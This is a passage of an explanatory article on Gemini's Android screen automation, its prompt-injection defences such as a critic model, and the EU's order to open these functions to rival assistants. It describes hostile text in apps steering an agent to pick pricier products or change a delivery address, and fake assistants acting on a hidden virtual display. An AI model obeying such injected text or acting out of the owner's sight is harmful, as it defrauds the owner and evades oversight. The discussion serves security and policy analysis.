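The critic seems the most useful of these for Android. If the owner asks for groceries and the planning model proposes a new delivery address, a critic that sees only the request and the proposed action has good reason to refuse. But the critic must be told what the action does, and Gemini acts by tapping screen coordinates, which don't identify the button underneath. Google would have to describe the button to the critic without letting hostile text into the description.

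Even a good critic would struggle to detect when hostile text has steered the agent's choice of product. If the owner asks for the cheapest pasta, adding a more expensive brand to the cart would still appear to fit the request. To know that another brand cost less, the critic would have to read the listings, and then the hostile text could influence it as well.

The lists of sites are also less useful inside an app. Chrome can often separate an advertisement from the page around it because the two come from different sites. In a delivery app, the advertisement, the reviews and the menu all appear in the same screenshot. Android can keep Gemini out of other apps, but it has no equally clear boundary within a single app. Chrome has a similar gap, since a review on a shop's own website counts as part of that website.

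### Has anyone outside Google tested it?

Google tests Chrome's agent with automated attacks, focusing on those delivered through social media posts and ads and those that could cause lasting harm. It also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach. But Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the defenses work, even in Chrome.

Nobody outside Google appears to have published a security test of Gemini's screen automation. The closest is a June 2026 report by the security firm SafeBreach, which found that message notifications could mislead Gemini's Android assistant. Google had already fixed the flaw on its servers in November 2025, according to TechRadar. Jungco (2026) reports no known exploitation in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

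Google's list of permitted apps may be part of the reason. Researchers normally test agents in simulated apps, where hostile text can't hurt anyone, but Gemini operates only the official versions of apps on the list. Researchers might therefore have to post hostile text in a real shopping app, where other people's agents could read it. Hu and colleagues decided against posting in real apps for a similar reason and altered saved screenshots instead. Google could make independent tests much easier by adding a practice shopping app to its list.

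## The European Union's order to open the same functions to rivals

Gemini may not remain the only assistant that can operate other apps on Android phones. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Google to open screen automation and ten other Android functions to rival assistants. Google must open most of these functions by August 2027. Europeans can already install ChatGPT or Claude as ordinary apps, but neither can fill a shopping cart in another app because Android reserves the necessary permission for preinstalled assistants. Google has asked a court to annul the order.

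### What Article 6(7) requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The Commission designated Android as such a platform in September 2023, and Google has had to comply in full since March 2024. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies "effective interoperability", free of charge, with the hardware and software features that its own services use. A downloaded assistant should therefore be able to use the same Android features as Gemini. Google may protect the integrity of Android, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

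The article doesn't mention AI assistants or wake words, so a gatekeeper could argue for years about what it has to open. A specification decision is meant to prevent this by listing the steps the company must take. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* describes the procedure, which can last no more than six months. The Commission opened the Android procedure on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April, accepted comments until 13 May and adopted the final decision 11 days before the deadline.

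The decision is binding, but it doesn't find that Google broke the law, and it carries no fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate non-compliance case, which can lead to a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### The 11 functions

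About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision. The Commission argues that Google can put Gemini on those phones and give it deep access to the operating system. It says rivals can offer assistants on the same phones, but Android reserves many of the functions that make an assistant useful "almost exclusively" for Gemini.

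The decision covers 11 functions in four groups. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

| Group | Function | What a rival assistant could do | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own phrase, even with the display off | No |
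| Context | Central access to app data on the phone | Search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions like those of Magic Cue | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Call functions that apps offer, as with AppFunctions | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps through Computer Control | Yes |
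| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness | Yes |
| Resources | On-device models in the system | Use Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Run them under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the owner does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 12 functions instead of 11. The April draft had 13. *Keeping the Gate* treats access to Google's own apps as a separate function that was kept under a new name, while the Commission now appears to include it in structured integration.

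The order covers functions on the phone but not Google's cloud models. A rival would get Computer Control's virtual display and simulated touchscreen but would have to supply the model that decides where to tap. If that model ran in a data center, as Gemini's does, the screenshots would go to the rival's servers. Rivals could build their own dictation features, but the order does not give them the cloud model that polishes Rambler's text.

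### Computer Control and AppFunctions for rivals

The Commission names Computer Control as a screen automation function that Google currently reserves for its own services. The Commission's example is ordering everything on a shopping list through a supermarket's app, which is close to the example Google used in May. Under the decision, someone could ask ChatGPT to do this instead of Gemini.

Some of the present safeguards would also apply to rivals because they are part of Android. A rival would presumably face the same consent dialog, the six-app limit for each session and the ban on starting while the phone is locked. But Google's help page describes stopping before payment as something Gemini does, and nothing in Google's guide to Computer Control suggests that the framework enforces it. Unless the certification terms forbid it, a rival could therefore tap "Place order" itself, a step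 Gemini leaves to the owner.

It is also unclear which apps a rival could operate. Google limits Gemini to a list of permitted apps, and the Commission's questions and answers don't mention that list. If the list applied to rivals too, Google would decide which apps its competitors could automate. If it applied only to Gemini, a rival could try banking and messaging apps from the first day, as Doubao did in China.

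Structured integration should be easier to open safely, because an app's developer decides which functions to offer. The Commission names AppFunctions as Android's method of structured integration. The decision also covers tasks in eight of Google's own apps: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without access to the owner's calendar, for example, an assistant can't work out when she needs a taxi to the airport.

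App makers may have less choice than this suggests. In Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber reads the decision to mean that a company such as Slack couldn't open its app to Gemini while refusing other assistants. The Commission says apps choose which tasks to make available "to AI services", but this leaves unclear whether they can choose between those services. A company may trust Google with its customers' messages but not every certified competitor.

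Most of the order probably doesn't apply to Connected Apps, which Gemini tries first. A cloud link between Gemini and a restaurant-booking service doesn't pass through Android, so Article 6(7) would barely apply to it. Rivals can ask the same services for links. But even if Google complies fully, an assistant with few such links would have to use the slower method of tapping through screens more often than Gemini does.

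The measures apply to other manufacturers' Android phones as well as Google's, and Google has to implement them. They don't require better hardware than a phone already has. That could lead to a dispute over the 12 GB memory requirement for Gemini Intelligence, because a rival might say its assistant runs well on a phone with 8 GB.

### Certificates and deadlines

The five functions that may need a certificate are the ones that let an assistant act in apps or draw on the owner's data across them. Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but not commercial ones, and the conditions must be objective and the same for everyone. Google and independent certifiers will both assess applicants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks.

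| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the functions, in Android 18 or by this date at the latest |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 or by this date at the latest |

The draft had set most deadlines at 1 January 2027, so Google gained seven months. A rival that applies on 1 May should have an answer by the end of that month, which leaves it only about nine weeks to finish its product before August. Google must let it test the functions earlier.

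### Google's security objections

Google said on the day of the decision that phone makers already vet the assistants that get powerful permissions, and that the order would remove this safeguard (Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*). *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) gave the fullest version of Google's case on 5 August, with the support of 12 outside security specialists. Several of them work for testing and certification companies and know the subject well, though some of their employers might also sell the required checks.

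Prompt injection can hijack an agent, and published tests found Gemini models vulnerable as well. That risk is a good reason to test every assistant that reads screens, but a poor objection to giving rivals the same access as Google.

Malicious apps are a stronger argument for caution. A scammer could publish a fake assistant and persuade people over the phone to install it and grant it screen automation. The fake assistant could then open their other apps on a virtual display that they aren't looking at. A preinstalled assistant carries less of this risk because the manufacturer knows who made it. A certificate requirement should stop most such apps, because developers would first have to pass a security assessment.

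But Kleidermacher and Liderman say that the decision also requires Google to let people bypass certification and give any app screen automation. Neither the Commission's questions and answers nor *Keeping the Gate* mentions this requirement, so it is unclear how the bypass would work. If it is just another "Allow" button, Google is right to worry, because a caller who can persuade someone to install a fake assistant can probably persuade them to ignore a warning too.

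Google also objects that apps need no certificate to access ambient data. It warns that any app could get continuous, hidden access to the microphone and screen. The Commission says that rivals get this access under the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google, so "hidden" seems too strong. Still, the division is odd, because an assistant may need a certificate to tap a button in a banking app but not to watch the screen while the owner checks her balance, which many people would find more intrusive.

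They also complain in their post that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without any oversight by Google. *Keeping the Gate*, which cites the decision paragraph by paragraph, describes a much larger role for Google, which approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. Both accounts may be accurate if Google has no say in an individual approval but can intervene before and after it.

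Gruber goes further and writes that the decision allows Google no checks on or oversight of rival assistants. His claim is inconsistent with the certification scheme, at least for the five functions the scheme covers.

### Does Google remain the gatekeeper?

Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis makes the opposite criticism, that certification leaves Google in charge of the functions its competitors need most. An assistant that can only answer questions is little competition for one that can carry out tasks such as ordering dinner, and Google helps decide when a rival's assistant can carry out such tasks.

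The conditions are vague enough to make this a serious problem. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities. Google has to turn these phrases into a test, and it could write one that suits Gemini. It also appoints the body that hears appeals.

The Commission took a harder line with Apple in a March 2025 decision about watches, headphones and other devices that connect to iPhones. It wrote that a gatekeeper can't be free to choose who benefits from Article 6(7), and that distrust of other companies is no justification, because outsiders can't verify trust. The analysis describes the two positions as contradictory, and the likelier explanation it offers is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices.

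That explanation makes sense for screen automation, because an assistant can change a delivery address or message a driver and headphones can't. Some check on such assistants seems necessary, and the main question is who should run it. The best protection against abuse of the check would be to put Gemini through the same test and publish the results. The studies of hostile text suggest that hardly any agent would pass a strict test today, and a threshold that Gemini couldn't meet would be hard to defend as non-discriminatory.

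According to the analysis, the Commission is also likely to have trouble checking whether Google complies. The draft often required particular programming interfaces, which outsiders can call and test, but for several functions the final text requires only a result. Most of Google's progress reports will also become public only if the Commission requests versions without confidential details. Someone could still test the result for screen automation fairly directly by giving Gemini and a rival the same grocery list on the same phone and comparing how often Android interrupts each of them, how long a screenshot takes to arrive and which apps they can open. But the two assistants use different models, so a slower result wouldn't prove that Google had held the rival back.

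### The economic case for the order

Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports the measures. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) argues that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that can't work properly on that phone has no other way to reach them. More users also give Google more interactions to learn from, which improves Gemini and attracts still more users. At some point the market could "tip", leaving rivals too far behind to catch up.

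Scott Morton compares this with web search. Google paid Apple about 36% of the relevant search revenue to make its search engine the default on Apple's devices, and in 2024 an American court found that Google had used such agreements to maintain its monopoly illegally. By then the authorities had spent more than a decade trying to address Google's conduct in search, with little success. She would rather prevent a monopoly in assistants than try to break one up later. She also expects European start-ups to invest more if they know they can reach Android's users on equal terms.

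Screen automation fits her argument about learning well, because Google can study the tasks that fail, while a rival without access to Computer Control has no comparable tasks to study. It fits the argument about lost customers less well so far, because Gemini's automation is still so slow that few people would choose an assistant for it. Kleidermacher and Liderman also point out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day without these privileges. The home button and the wake word probably matter more to rivals now, since people use them many times a day, but that could change if automation becomes fast and reliable.

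Other companies' apps can already send requests to Gemini Nano, and the decision adds a guarantee of equal performance. Scott Morton, writing about the April draft, overstates one restriction when she says Google reserves AICore and Gemini Nano for its own services.

The order's opponents include ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, which told the Commission that the draft would discourage innovation across Android and regulate Google like a public utility. Google has less reason to invest in a new function if it has to give competitors the same access on the day Gemini gets it. But it would keep the advantage of a better model, which determines much of the quality of screen automation.

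Gruber thinks the most likely outcome is that Google builds everything and no major assistant uses it. He points to Apple, which built a way for other companies to use their own browser engines on iPhones in the EU, and none did. The comparison is weaker for screen automation, because a browser company would have to adapt and maintain an engine for one region, while OpenAI and Anthropic already have models that operate computers by reading screens. Those models would need a connection to Computer Control and a certificate. Structured integration takes more work, because apps have to offer functions before any assistant can call them.

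### What is available in the EU, and the court case

Screen automation isn't available in any EU country. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*, reported three new countries for it in November, none in the EU. So the Commission's example of an assistant ordering food describes something Gemini can't yet do in the EU either.

Google hasn't clearly confirmed Rambler, Create My Widget or Proactive Assistance for any EU country, and on its web page it promises only "select countries and languages". Its promise to Germany in May had no date.

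Europe also lacks Gemini Tasks, Google's separate cloud agent. It reached 184 more markets in early December, and a Google representative said the company was working on bringing it to Europe (Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*). In September, when the agent was still called Gemini Spark, The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) noted that Google had given no reason for leaving Europe out.

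The DMA is a plausible reason the EU lacks screen automation. Britain has data protection rules much like the EU's but isn't subject to the DMA, and it got the feature. Apple has blamed the law for delaying its new version of Siri in the EU. But Google may also be waiting for translations or for agreements with local apps.

Gruber says Google might remove Gemini's special access in the EU instead of sharing it, though he doubts that the decision allows this. It is less clear whether Google could withhold a function that never launched there. Article 6(7) gives rivals access to what is available to Google's own services, so Google might argue that screen automation isn't available to Gemini in Europe and needn't be shared. The Commission could answer that the decision names the function and sets a date for opening it. Apple similarly complained that the draft would extend interoperability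 beyond what a gatekeeper does with its own services.

On 28 September Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Google is also challenging a second decision from July, which requires it to share search data with competitors. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the two decisions would expose people's search histories and "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

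Challenging a Commission decision at the General Court doesn't automatically suspend it. Unless the court orders otherwise, Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027.
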